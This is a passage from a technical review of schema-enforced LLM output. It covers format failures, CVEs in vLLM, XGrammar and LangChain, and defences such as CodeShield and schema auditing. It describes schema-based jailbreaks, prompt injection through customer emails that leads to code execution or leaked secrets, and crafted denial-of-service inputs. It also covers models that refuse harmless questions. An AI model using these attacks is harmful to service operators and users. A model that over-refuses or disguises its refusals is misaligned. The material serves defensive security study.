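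Each retry adds to the cost. Suppose the shop doubles the limit after every truncated reply, from 2,048 to 4,096 and then 8,192 tokens, and the email causes the model to reach the limit each time. The model has then generated 14,336 tokens, seven times the original limit, and the shop still has no record. Fan's figures for Haiku show that a demanding schema can use up a limit without any attacker, so an application may already be close to its limit.

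The third method is to include something that triggers a refusal. A customer who wants to keep a bad review out of the shop's statistics could add a passage that the provider's filter will block. If the shop sends 50 reviews in one request, it may lose all 50 results to a single refusal. If it processes reviews in order and retries every failure, it may never get past the blocked one. Software engineers call an item like this a poison message. The shop also pays for the attempts, since Anthropic bills for the tokens generated before a refusal.

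A refusal can also erase earlier work. The sample code in Anthropic's older guide *Handle streaming refusals* resets the conversation when it detects a refusal. If an application uses this code and reads strangers' emails within one long conversation, a sender could wipe out all the earlier context with an email that triggers a refusal.

There appear to be no published success rates from 2025 or 2026 for any of these three methods against schema-enforced APIs. The closest figures describe accidents. Fan excluded 14 pairs of replies, less than 0.6% of the total, mainly because a filter or the server had rejected one of them, and these were ordinary test questions. That says nothing about how often a deliberate trigger would work. (A client can also crash some servers with a crafted schema, but this exploits flaws in the software that compiles it.)

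### Valid output with wrong values

Stronger enforcement prevents most accidental formatting errors, but the model still makes up values for required fields when the input doesn't supply them.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs but Reveals a Scale-Dependent Semantic Gap* (Chavan, September 2026) measured the validity of output separately from its content, which it scored from 0 to 1. It tested five small open models on 14 tasks: five in writing JSON, three in following a given schema, three in function calling, and three in extracting data from a business card, a receipt and a log. Each model did every task under three conditions: without enforcement, with Outlines and with XGrammar. With either engine, all five models produced 100% valid output.

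| Model | Valid without enforcement | Content score without enforcement | Content score, Outlines | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The gains in content score under constrained decoding seem to come from replies that had been invalid, not from fewer mistakes in valid ones. With 14 tasks, a validity rate of 78.6% means three invalid replies, and 92.9% means one. Llama-3.2-1B's content score rose by 0.215 under XGrammar, which multiplied by 14 is almost exactly 3. The same calculation gives 3 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1 each for Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini. We would expect these gains if each invalid reply went from 0 to full marks and the mistakes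 in valid replies remained.

In the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini extracted prices correctly but wrote them as strings, such as `"4.98"`, and scored 0 for content. Under constrained decoding, they wrote the number 4.98 and scored 1.

Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without enforcement, and scored 0.2. The schema required a list of at least one call, so the search alone was valid. If the model got full marks on the other 13 tasks, its average would be 13.2 divided by 14, or 0.943, which matches its score under XGrammar. Chavan concludes that the remaining gap depends on model size, but the evidence from the smallest model may consist of this one task.

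Requiring two calls would have forced the model to write another one, though not necessarily the email. Anthropic's API wouldn't accept that requirement, since it only supports a minimum list length of 0 or 1.

The score also misses some bad content, because Chavan checked only whether function calls named the right function and included the required arguments, not the quality of what was in them. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Larger models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but a schema validator still wouldn't catch them.

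### The accuracy cost of a format

Formats can also make a model's answers less accurate. Fan's June 2026 study compared four ways of getting an answer from GPT-4o-mini on the 100 mathematics problems:

| Format | Correct answers | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, reasoning step by step | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Long schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced tool call | 10% | 328 |

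Chance could explain the 9-point drop in JSON mode, but it could not plausibly explain the two larger drops. The forced call scored low because the model wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them.

The long schema, at 1,774 characters, left room for reasoning by asking for the known values, the approach, each step with a verification, and the final answer. Fan tested whether the length of the instructions caused the loss by asking for the same analysis in prose. Averaged over three runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with the short prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with JSON, so most of the loss came from the format. Truncation did not contribute, because none of the model's replies reached the limit.

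Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with the reasoning. Two other results are consistent with this. GPT-4o-mini scored almost as well with a small schema that had one field for reasoning (58.3%) as it did in free text (59.0%). When the model reasoned freely first and then put its solution into JSON, it scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4% when it did both at once.

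In the original runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same with the long schema (88.7%) as in free text (89.3%), but it scored only 60% and 63% in two later runs with the schema. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model, since Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. That may be right, but the later runs still weaken the claim that strong models are unaffected.

None of these tests used constrained decoding with a schema. Geng and colleagues tested it and found that it raised task scores by up to 4%. The results needn't conflict, because Geng's tasks included easy school mathematics. On such problems, JSON changed the scores of Fan's four main models by at most 4 points in either direction. On the hard problems, even a very short schema could lower scores if it left no room for reasoning. A schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's score from 56.3% to 17.0%.

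A developer who sees accuracy fall from 60% to 10% has a strong reason to loosen the format, for instance by making the tool call optional. When Fan did this with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy recovered to 57%, but the model called the tool for only 8 of the 100 problems. A program that reads the answer from the tool call's arguments would have found nothing in the other 92 replies. The developer would then have to extract those answers from prose, with all the faults of unenforced output.

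Slow schema compilation gives developers another reason to give up enforcement. In Chavan's tests, Outlines took an average of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds to compile a schema, depending on the model, and up to 19.5 seconds for the hardest one. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds, so developers may be able to avoid the delay and keep enforcement by switching engines.

Turning enforcement off may not restore the lost accuracy. Fan's long schema was only text in the prompt and was not enforced. The useful remedies were a shorter schema that kept a reasoning field, or a separate reasoning stage. Anthropic's API allows a separate reasoning stage with enforcement on, because its grammar doesn't apply to the model's thinking before the final answer. No study cited here measures how many developers relax enforcement to improve accuracy.

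### Retry, repair and default values

The refund record for order A17 was cut off at `"refund": 125`, so a strict parser raises an error and the shop pays nothing. The code around the parser determines what happens next.

Most programs try again. With a higher limit, the second reply will probably contain the full 1250, and this is what Anthropic recommends. Repeating the request unchanged is less reliable. If 72.1% of replies are valid, as for one of Hu and Wu's models, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one valid reply in three is

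$$1 - (1 - 0.721)^3 \approx 0.978$$

But the attempts usually aren't independent. Chavan repeated his tests at three temperatures, with three samples at each, and found that the failures were systematic, so the same input may fail all three times.

Retries can also lead a model to replace an accurate answer with an invented one. Suppose the email never states an amount and the model, without enforcement, writes `"refund": "unknown"`. The validator rejects the string, and the program sends the error message back with a request for a number. The model then returns 100, which passes every check even though the email contains no such figure.

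Refusals can also go unrecorded. Anthropic says that another Claude model will usually answer a request that the first one refused, and offers to switch models automatically. This is useful when the first model refused a harmless request. But if the application stores only the final object, people reviewing its records won't know that a model refused.

Some programs handle a truncated reply by asking the model to continue it, then joining the two pieces. One of Anthropic's code samples does this for ordinary text. It would probably fail with an enforced schema, because the grammar restarts and the second reply begins a new object. Joining the pieces would give `{"order": "A17", "refund": 125{"order": "A17"`, which is still malformed.

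Automatic repair is more dangerous in this example. A repair library closes the open bracket and returns `{"order": "A17", "refund": 125}`. The syntax is now valid, but the amount is a tenth of what it should be and the `needs_review` field is missing. If the shop's code treats a missing `needs_review` as false, it pays £125 without anyone reviewing the case, whereas a strict parser would have stopped the payment.

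Fan's scoring program has a fallback of this kind, which takes the last number in the text when it can't find the answer in a JSON object. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where a wrong number just counts as a wrong answer, and it let Fan report that extraction never failed. But 49 of Haiku's 100 replies had reached the token limit, and 45 of those were wrong. A live application with the same fallback would have passed on about 45 wrong numbers without a parsing error.

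Default values hide failures even more completely because they leave no trace of what the model wrote. One of Anthropic's samples returns an empty string when a reply contains no text. Anthropic's PHP library can return `null` when parsing fails, so code that handles only successful results silently skips the record.

Developers may also put the default into the instructions. SubQ's *Structured outputs*, another provider's guide, suggests telling the model to write 0 in a field for financial exposure when it doesn't apply. Nobody can then tell a real zero from a missing value. If the phone shop did this with refunds of £100, £200 and one unknown amount, its average refund would be £100 instead of £150. OpenAI's schemas let a field hold either a number or `null`, which keeps the two cases distinct as long as the program that reads the record doesn't turn `null` into zero.

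## Flaws in the software that compiles schemas and reads output

Besides the model, structured output depends on a grammar engine, which compiles the schema before generation, and a parser, which turns the model's text into usable values afterwards. Since 2025, researchers have reported serious bugs in both, many of them in vLLM, open-source software that companies run on their own machines to offer a model through an API.

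Each flaw described here has a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and most have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The developers have fixed all of these flaws, which now threaten only systems running old versions. Outsiders can't tell whether the closed services of OpenAI and Google ever had similar flaws.

### Caches without a limit

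Grammar engines cache compiled grammars, so if the phone shop sends the same refund schema with every email, the engine compiles it only once. But if every request has a new schema, each one adds an entry to the cache.

Distinct schemas are easy to produce, because changing one field name is enough. Eight lower-case letters alone give 26<sup>8</sup>, or about 209 billion, possible names. Suppose that each compiled grammar takes up 2 MB and that the server has 64 GB of free memory (both figures are invented). The number of distinct schemas that fills the memory is

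$$N = \frac{64{,}000\ \text{MB}}{2\ \text{MB}} = 32{,}000$$

At 20 requests a second, this takes about 27 minutes. The replies can be very short, so the model does almost no computation.

vLLM had this problem twice in the spring of 2025. In CVE-2025-29770, the cache belonged to the grammar engine Outlines and was on disk. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-29770*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, a stream of short requests with unique schemas could use up all the disk space. Choosing a different grammar engine didn't protect the operator, because a client could select Outlines for an individual request. The flaw affected only vLLM's older V0 engine.

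CVE-2025-32381 followed three weeks later. It concerned XGrammar's cache in the server's main memory and affected both vLLM engines. *vLLM vulnerable to Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar cache* (2025), an entry in OSV's database of open-source flaws, lists only one workaround for existing versions, which is to keep untrusted users away from the API. According to Kodem's *CVE-2025-32381*, XGrammar's developers fixed the flaw by limiting the size of the cache. A stream of unique schemas could presumably still push other users' grammars out of the limited cache, but this would only slow the server down.

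### Schemas that crash the server

Some schemas could stop a server with a single request. In CVE-2025-48942, one misspelt type name was enough, as OSV's *vLLM DOS* shows with an error log:

1. vLLM compiled the schema in a background thread, where XGrammar raised an error.
2. The scheduler, which decides what the server works on next, asked the thread for the compiled grammar and received the error instead.
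3. No code at that point handled the error, so it ended the scheduler's main loop and the whole server shut down.

One client's bad schema therefore cut off every other user, and a developer could have caused this with a typo. The CVE entry, MITRE's *vLLM DOS* (2025), mentions a similar flaw, CVE-2025-48943, in which an invalid regular expression had the same effect.

The MITRE record gives the misspelt-type flaw a severity of 6.5, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48942* gives it only 4.3. Red Hat, a Linux software company, argues that the flaw doesn't affect the availability of the underlying system. The higher score is a better guide for someone who runs a service such as a shop's assistant, because a crash leaves customers without the assistant even though the machine keeps running.

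A deeply nested grammar can also crash the engine. GCVE's *xgrammar vulnerable to DoS via multi-layer nesting* (2026) describes a grammar with 30,000 layers of nested parentheses that made XGrammar run out of memory (CVE-2026-25048). Parsers commonly handle a nested bracket by calling the same function again, and every unfinished call takes up space on the stack, a memory area of fixed size. If each call took 300 bytes, 30,000 calls would need 9 MB, more than the 8 MB or so that Linux usually allows. When the stack overflows, the operating system ends the program, and ordinary error handling can't prevent that.

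### Large grammars and nested repetition

A valid schema can also keep an engine busy for a very long time. Version 0.1.23 of XGrammar introduced an optimizer, which rewrites grammars so that they run faster. According to OSV's *xgrammar vulnerable to denial of service by huge enum grammar* (2025), the optimizer was extremely slow on grammars of more than 100,000 characters (CVE-2025-58446). An `enum` can reach that size without anyone intending an attack. If the phone shop listed 5,000 products with 20-character names, the names alone would total 100,000 characters.

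Short regular expressions can be just as costly. An engine may compile a regular expression into a state machine, which keeps track of how much of the pattern the text has matched. "Exactly ten digits" needs 11 states, one for each count from zero to ten, and ten groups of ten digits need 101. If each level of nesting repeats its contents *r* times, the number of states for *d* levels is

$$S(d) = r^d + 1$$

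With *r* = 10, six levels need about a million states and ten levels need ten billion. Each level adds only six characters to the pattern, so limiting its length would do little to prevent this growth.

Before version 0.24.0, vLLM passed a client's regular expression to the grammar engine without a time limit, so one request could indefinitely hang a worker, the process that runs the model (CVE-2026-55574; MITRE, *vLLM*, 2026). vLLM didn't check patterns sent to XGrammar. For Outlines, it rejected patterns with lookahead (the feature at issue in the dispute over the prefix-tree attack) but didn't estimate how complex a pattern would become.

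GitLab's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) attributes the hang to exponential growth in the number of states, but its example pattern doesn't fit this explanation well. The pattern puts one unlimited repetition directly inside another, which matches the same strings as a single repetition and should need only a few states. Such patterns are notorious for slowing down a different kind of software, which tries every possible way of matching a text. The missing time limit was a flaw whatever caused the hang.

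The first fix was incomplete. In August 2026, five weeks after the original disclosure, OSV's *vLLM* (2026) reported the same flaw in a third grammar engine, lm-format-enforcer (CVE-2026-73556). A time limit can also reject harmless schemas that compile slowly, such as the hardest one that Chavan gave to Outlines.

### Access and reported attacks on schema compilers

These compile-time flaws all threatened availability, and none exposed data or gave an attacker control of the server. To exploit them, an attacker had to be able to submit a schema, grammar or regular expression, as an API client can. A customer who only sends text to the phone shop's assistant couldn't have exploited the flaws unless the shop built its schemas from that text.

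The table gives the affected versions, the severity and a label from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for known exploitation. "Poc" means proof of concept, a public demonstration of the flaw. A dash means the cited record gives no value. The figures for CVE-2025-32381 come from MITRE's *Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar unbounded cache in memory* (2025) and those for CVE-2026-25048 from MITRE's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026).

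| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity | CISA label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-29770: cache on disk | vLLM before 0.8.0 | 0.8.0 | – | – |
| CVE-2025-32381: cache in memory | XGrammar before 0.1.18 | 0.1.18 (vLLM 0.8.4) | 6.5 | none |
| CVE-2025-48942: invalid schema | vLLM 0.8.0 to 0.8.5.post1 | 0.9.0 | 6.5 | poc |
| CVE-2025-58446: large grammar | XGrammar 0.1.23 | 0.1.24 | – | – |
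| CVE-2026-25048: deep nesting | XGrammar before 0.1.32 | 0.1.32 | – | none |
| CVE-2026-55574: slow pattern | vLLM before 0.24.0 | 0.24.0 | 8.7, or 7.5 on an older scale | none |
| CVE-2026-73556: slow pattern, third engine | vLLM before 0.26.0 | 0.26.0 | – | – |

No real attacks appear in the records, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. CISA labelled CVE-2026-55574 47 minutes after its publication, and CVE-2025-32381 within an hour and a half. Labels assigned so early can't reflect later attacks. They can also omit public demonstrations. For example, CVE-2026-25048 is labelled "none", although its advisory includes a demonstration script.

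The two vulnerabilities with a severity score of 6.5 are rated as requiring an account with basic rights, while CVE-2026-55574 is rated as requiring no login. All three attacks use ordinary API requests, so in practice an attacker probably needs credentials only if the operator requires an access key.

### The Qwen3-Coder parser

A flaw in how vLLM reads model output let that output run as code on the server. vLLM has separate parsers for different model families because the families write tool calls in different notations. The parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, had to convert each argument from text to the type given in the tool's schema. If the schema specified an integer, the text `12` became the number 12.

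When the schema gave no type, or one the parser didn't recognise, the parser passed the text to `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code and returns the result. The developers may have used it because it's a convenient way to turn a list written as text into a Python list.

Suppose the phone shop has a tool for looking up orders, and its schema gives no type for the order number. A customer asks about order `15-2`. The parser runs this text as a Python subtraction, and the tool looks up order 13. This mistake is harmless, but Python code can also open files and start other programs, so an attacker could have done anything that the server software had permission to do.

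According to OSV's *vLLM has remote code execution vulnerability in the tool call parser* (2026), this flaw, CVE-2025-9141, required three conditions:

1. The operator had turned on automatic tool choice.
2. The operator had selected the Qwen3-Coder parser.
3. The type of the argument was missing or unrecognised.

The operator controls the first two conditions, but in an API the client normally writes the tool's schema and can leave out a type. Any authenticated user could then run code on the server by getting the model to write that code into an argument. The advisory doesn't discuss third parties, but if the phone shop's own tool had an untyped argument, a prompt injection in a customer's email might have had the same effect.

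The server ran the code before the application received the tool call, so the phone shop couldn't have prevented the attack by checking the arguments. The output boundary was inside the serving software, one step earlier than most application developers would expect.

According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, vLLM's developers added the vulnerable parser in July 2025, then disclosed and fixed the flaw on 20 August. It affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and version 0.10.1.1 contains the fix.

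Its severity score is 8.8, with the highest rating for possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw important but not critical, because the attacker needs a valid login, and adds that it never affected Red Hat's own products. A login would be easy to get on a service that anyone can sign up for. In December 2025, Cybersecurity Help's *#VU120262 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in vLLM* (2025) listed no public exploit, and none of these advisories reports an attack.

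### Slow patterns in a parser

A parser can also threaten availability. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51171* (2026) describes several regular expressions in vLLM that could take extremely long to process certain texts, including one in the parser for the Phi-4-mini model (CVE-2025-71379). vLLM's developers had written these expressions and the attacker supplied the text that made them slow, whereas in CVE-2026-55574 the client supplied the harmful pattern itself.

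The delay comes from backtracking, in which a program tries one way of matching a text, fails and goes back to try another. Consider a pattern that looks for one or more groups, each with one or more letters. A text of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps between letters, and each gap may or may not separate two groups, so the number of possible readings is

$$2^{\,n-1}$$

The number of readings grows from 8 for four letters to more than 500 million for 30. If the text fails to match at its end, a simple program may try every reading before it reports a failure.

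The flaw affected versions from 0.6.3 until the fix in 0.9.0. Its severity is only 4.3, and an attacker needs an account with basic rights. The record contains no reports of attacks.

### LangChain's reserved key

A flaw in LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, could let model output expose secrets (CVE-2025-68664). LangChain often saves objects, such as messages, in a form like JSON and rebuilds them later. It marks these saved objects with a reserved key, `lc`. The functions that saved data did not escape this key when it appeared in ordinary data, so LangChain later treated that data as one of its own objects.

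The flaw resembles a mistake in a notebook kept by the phone shop's staff, where every line starting with "TO DO" is an instruction from the manager. A clerk copies in a customer's comment that starts with "TO DO", and the next clerk follows it. The first clerk's error was to copy the comment without marking it as a customer's words; the second clerk did nothing unusual. Cyata (2025), the security company that found the flaw, likewise places it in the saving step and says that it went unnoticed for two and a half years.

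The attacker doesn't need access to the saved data. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, a copy of LangChain's advisory, describes the most common route. A prompt injection influences extra fields that accompany the model's reply, and LangChain saves and reloads these fields while streaming the output. The application then treats the reloaded data as trusted, even though the attacker chose some of it.

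When LangChain rebuilt the false object, an attacker could gain two things:

- **Secrets.** LangChain could fill an object with values from the server's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. This feature was on by default.
- **Side effects.** LangChain could create objects from a list of approved classes, using settings that the attacker had chosen. Some classes contact a network address as soon as a program creates them.

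Cyata found a class that sent a secret to an address the attacker chose, so even an attacker who never saw the model's replies could have stolen a password. Cyata did not find a way to run code directly by loading an object. Code could run only if the application later used the object to fill in a certain kind of template.

MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3, compared with 8.8 for the Qwen3-Coder parser flaw, which gave attackers full control of the server. The LangChain flaw scores higher mainly because it requires no login and can harm systems beyond the vulnerable software. CISA labels it "poc" (proof of concept), and neither Cyata nor LangChain reports an actual attack or measures how often a prompt injection places the key in a reply. Cyata sells security products for this kind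 of software, so its broader claims warrant some caution.

Cyata reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and LangChain published its advisory later that month. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fix the saving functions. They also no longer load secrets by default, shorten the list of approved classes, and block the risky templates unless a developer allows them. Cyata mentions a closely related flaw in LangChain's JavaScript version, CVE-2025-68665.

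### Hostile strings in valid JSON

Even when the serving software and the JSON parser work correctly, an application can be vulnerable if it inserts a string from the model into text that another program reads as instructions.

Take a customer named O'Brien. The model returns `{"surname": "O'Brien"}`, which is valid JSON and matches the schema. The application pastes the name into a database query:

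```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

In the database language SQL, an apostrophe ends a string. The database therefore reads `O` as the name and `Brien'` as part of the command, and reports an error. An attacker would put text after the apostrophe that forms a working command.

Different kinds of receiving programs treat different characters as special. The examples below are harmless, and all their values are valid JSON strings.

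| Receiving program | Value from the model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Database | `O'Brien` | The apostrophe ends the name early |
| Shell, which runs typed commands | `R&D.txt` | The `&` ends the first command, and the shell tries to run `D.txt` as a second one |
| Web browser | `<b>Great phone</b>` | The browser shows the review in bold instead of displaying the tags |
| File system | `../prices` | The two dots lead out of the folder that the application meant to use |

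JSON's rules for escaping special characters protect only the JSON itself. For example, a model must write a quotation mark inside a string as `\"`, and the parser removes the backslash when it reads the value. The application must then escape the quotation mark again, following the rules of the program that receives it next.

*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, covers this class of error. It lists possible results including stolen browser sessions, access to forbidden files and code execution on the server. OWASP's main advice is to "treat the model as any other user" and to validate its responses before they reach other functions. Cyata similarly calls model output "an untrusted input".

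The rule holds because anyone whose text reaches the model can influence its output. The output therefore deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text in the prompt. OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to additional functions. If the phone shop's assistant reads customers' emails and has full access to the database, every customer who emails has a possible route to the database. The attacker needs no account, and the possible loss depends on what the receiving program is allowed to do.

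For databases, OWASP recommends parameterised queries. The application sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the name separately, so the database never reads an apostrophe in the name as part of the command. For web pages, the application should replace `<` with a code that the browser displays as an ordinary character. OWASP gives no figures on how often applications skip these steps.

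Neither measure helps if the model writes the whole command. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks a chat assistant for a query that deletes every table in a database, and the application runs it without review. The query does what the user asked and contains no misplaced apostrophe or hidden instruction. Only a check on the command, or a database account without permission to delete tables, would stop it.

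## Defences and what each one stops

Several parties can defend a structured-output system. The model's developer trains the model, the API provider runs it and can inspect its inputs and outputs, and the application developer writes the schema and the code that acts on the result. Which defence helps depends on who is attacking. A client who attacks the provider writes his own schema and will leave safeguards out of it. A customer who emails the phone shop can't change the shop's schema or code, so safeguards there still protect the shop.

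### Training the model to answer in harmless code

A Python grammar lets the model write only code, so a safe reply must also be code. GPT-5's `pass` was such a reply, but an attacker could ban the keyword. Zhang, Lu and Li therefore designed CodeShield, which trains a model to answer with varied, ordinary programs unrelated to the request, which they call honeypot code. If someone asked for the function that insults customers, a trained model might write one that sorts a list of prices.

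The training has four steps:

1. Zhang, Lu and Li filtered a public safety data set for requests for malicious code, which gave 744, and had a language model expand these to 2,000.
2. For each request, they collected a refusal in prose, a harmful program that the target model itself wrote under the grammar, and five harmless programs drawn at random from a large code collection.
3. They arranged these in pairs of a better and a worse answer. Five pairs per request put the refusal above a harmless program, and five put a harmless program above the harmful one, which makes 20,000 pairs in all.
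4. They trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and added 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve its programming ability.

DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For a request *x* with better answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and worse answer *y*<sup>−</sup>, it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\bigr), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

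Here *P<sub>θ</sub>* is the model in training, *P*<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before training, *β* is a constant, and *σ* maps any number to the range 0 to 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so both scores are 0, *σ* is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the harmless program and halves that of the harmful one, then with *β* = 1 the difference in scores is log 4, *σ* is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

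The pairs teach the model to rank refusals first, harmless code second and harmful code last. A mask removes tokens but keeps the ratios between the probabilities of those that remain, so when the grammar removes the refusal, harmless code should take its place. Ordinary refusal training only ranks the refusal above the harmful code, so it doesn't teach the model to prefer harmless code when the refusal is removed.

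The table shows the average ASR on the two collections of malicious coding tasks.

| Model | Python grammar: untreated | Python grammar: refusal training | Python grammar: CodeShield | No grammar: untreated | No grammar: CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 28.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 71.9% | 22.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 54.5% | 4.8% |

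After treatment with CodeShield, models carried out the request in at most 3.3% of replies under the grammar. Oddly, the treated Qwen2.5-7B complied four times as often without the grammar as with it, so an attacker would now do better to leave the grammar out.

Zhang, Lu and Li also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. A second language model read each harmless reply and tightened the grammar to exclude it, for up to ten rounds. The ASR changed little and never exceeded 12.6%. This test probably understates the risk, because they scored only the reply from the last round, and a real attacker would keep the most harmful reply from any round.

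The effect on programming ability varies by model. On two standard sets of coding problems, the share that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved at the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9%, and LLaMA3-8B's fell from 53.7% to 46.9%. Zhang, Lu and Li call the loss acceptable, which is generous for LLaMA3-8B, which solved about one-eighth fewer problems than before. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 49.3% to 51.5%, presumably because of the extra coding tasks, which may also hide some of the damage to the other two models.

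All three models are small, and the tests of the defence used Python grammars. It is not known whether the defence also works for tool calls or for a JSON schema with fixed values. Another problem is that a program that requested code receives valid code that does something else, and nothing marks it as a refusal. If the model mistakes a harmless request for a malicious one, the developer may take the result for an ordinary bug.

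Chen and colleagues used a similar idea for multiple-choice questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful questions paired with refusals. The model then refused harmless multiple-choice questions too, so it had apparently learned to refuse the format. Adding 210 harmless questions in the same format fixed this. On 60 new harmful questions, the ASR fell from 65.0% to 0%, while accuracy on 60 harmless ones rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. The true ASR could still be about 5%, since no successful attacks in 60 trials is consistent with that rate.

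Tool calls may also need their own training examples. Nawal and colleagues found that refusals in prose carried over cleanly to tool calls in only three of seven models, and Gupta and colleagues also found the transfer unreliable.

### Room to decline in the format

An application developer can't retrain a commercial model but can give it a permitted way to say no. The phone shop could use this schema for its replies to customers:

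```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["ok", "declined", "needs_human"] },
    "reply": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["status", "reply"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model writes `status` first, so it can set it to "declined" and leave `reply` empty. If `status` came last, the model would already have written the insult before reaching it.

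The best evidence for this design comes from the multiple-choice tests, where Chen and colleagues added "I refuse to answer" as a fifth option. On the English questions, this cut GPT-4o's ASR from 34.3% to 1.3%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 4.7% to 0.3% and GPT-5's from 4.3% to 0.7%. It also worked for DeepSeek-V3.2 but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-4o, a system prompt that stressed safety worked just as well without changing the options.

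None of these tests enforced a grammar, so the effect on schema-enforced output is a plausible extrapolation. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how often models pick the refusal option on harmless questions. Each time this happens, the model leaves a customer's question unanswered, and "needs_human" also takes up staff time. A customer could try to trigger either value to disrupt the shop.

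Providers also let the model refuse outside the schema, for example through OpenAI's `refusal` field. Refusals from Anthropic's API include a `stop_details` object that names the policy category, and Anthropic recommends tracking refusals separately from errors. According to Anthropic's older guide, refusals will continue until the application removes or changes the refused turn. Removing only that turn keeps the rest of the conversation.

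Giving the model a way to refuse helps only if the model uses it. OpenAI introduced its refusal field together with schema enforcement in 2024, but the fixed-value attack still succeeded on nearly every request to GPT-4o.

For tool calls, the equivalent exit is automatic tool choice. In the 2024 tests by Wu and colleagues, it almost eliminated harmful arguments from GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro still produced them for about a third of requests. They expect developers to need more precise prompts to get the calls they want, but they didn't measure this drawback. Fan's mathematics tests suggest that it can be large, since GPT-4o-mini rarely called a tool when it was optional.

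A warning can keep the forced call and still leave room for a refusal. Wu and colleagues added a note that told the model to check whether the function was safe and, if it wasn't, to write an apology in the argument. They tried the note in two places and allowed up to five tries per request:

| Position of the warning | GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
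|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| End of the user's message | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| End of the tool description | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning worked better in the tool description for GPT-4o, perhaps because the harmful request was there too. But in this attack the client writes the description, so the provider would have to add the warning to it. Wu and colleagues tested only 50 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so we don't know how often the warning would make the model apologise needlessly.

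The apology also reaches the tool, so the phone shop's email function will send the customer the `message` "I'm sorry, but I can't write this" unless the code checks for it. A separate `status` argument would be easier to check than the wording of an apology.

### Guards that read the schema

A guard that checks only the prompt misses a harmful request in the schema, so the provider can have the guard check the schema as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this schema auditing against their fixed-value attack. It cut the attack's average success rate across three models and five benchmarks from 95.8% to 7.9%.

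On AdvBench, the safety classifier Llama Guard detected 97.7% of the attacks, a moderation API 90.2%, and GPT-4o with an auditing prompt all of them. Zhang and colleagues calculate the remaining success rate from the detection rate *D*:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{guarded}} = (1 - D) \times \text{ASR}_{\text{unguarded}}$$

Llama Guard would leave 2.3% when the target is GPT-4o, which complied with every request. The formula assumes the guard is equally likely to catch attacks that would have worked and those that would have failed. This assumption makes little difference here because nearly all the attacks would have worked.

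The fixed-value attack is easy to catch because the request appears in the schema as readable text. But even a guard that reads the prompt and the schema together missed about three quarters of attacks that used a less obvious variant.

Schema auditing can also block legitimate work. If the phone shop sorts abusive emails with an `enum` that lists common insults, an auditor could reject the schema unless it identifies the insults as labels for other people's words.

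Checking the output instead has the same problem. The record `{"quote": "Only an idiot would buy this phone."}` looks the same whether the sentence is a customer's complaint that the shop wants to file or an insult that the model has just written. Zhang and colleagues constructed an attack whose output looks like a legitimate safety audit, so a guard that sees only the output must either block real audits or let the attack through. They add that output checks are slow and costly, and that OpenAI's and Google's APIs often omit them.

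### Asking the model to inspect the whole interaction

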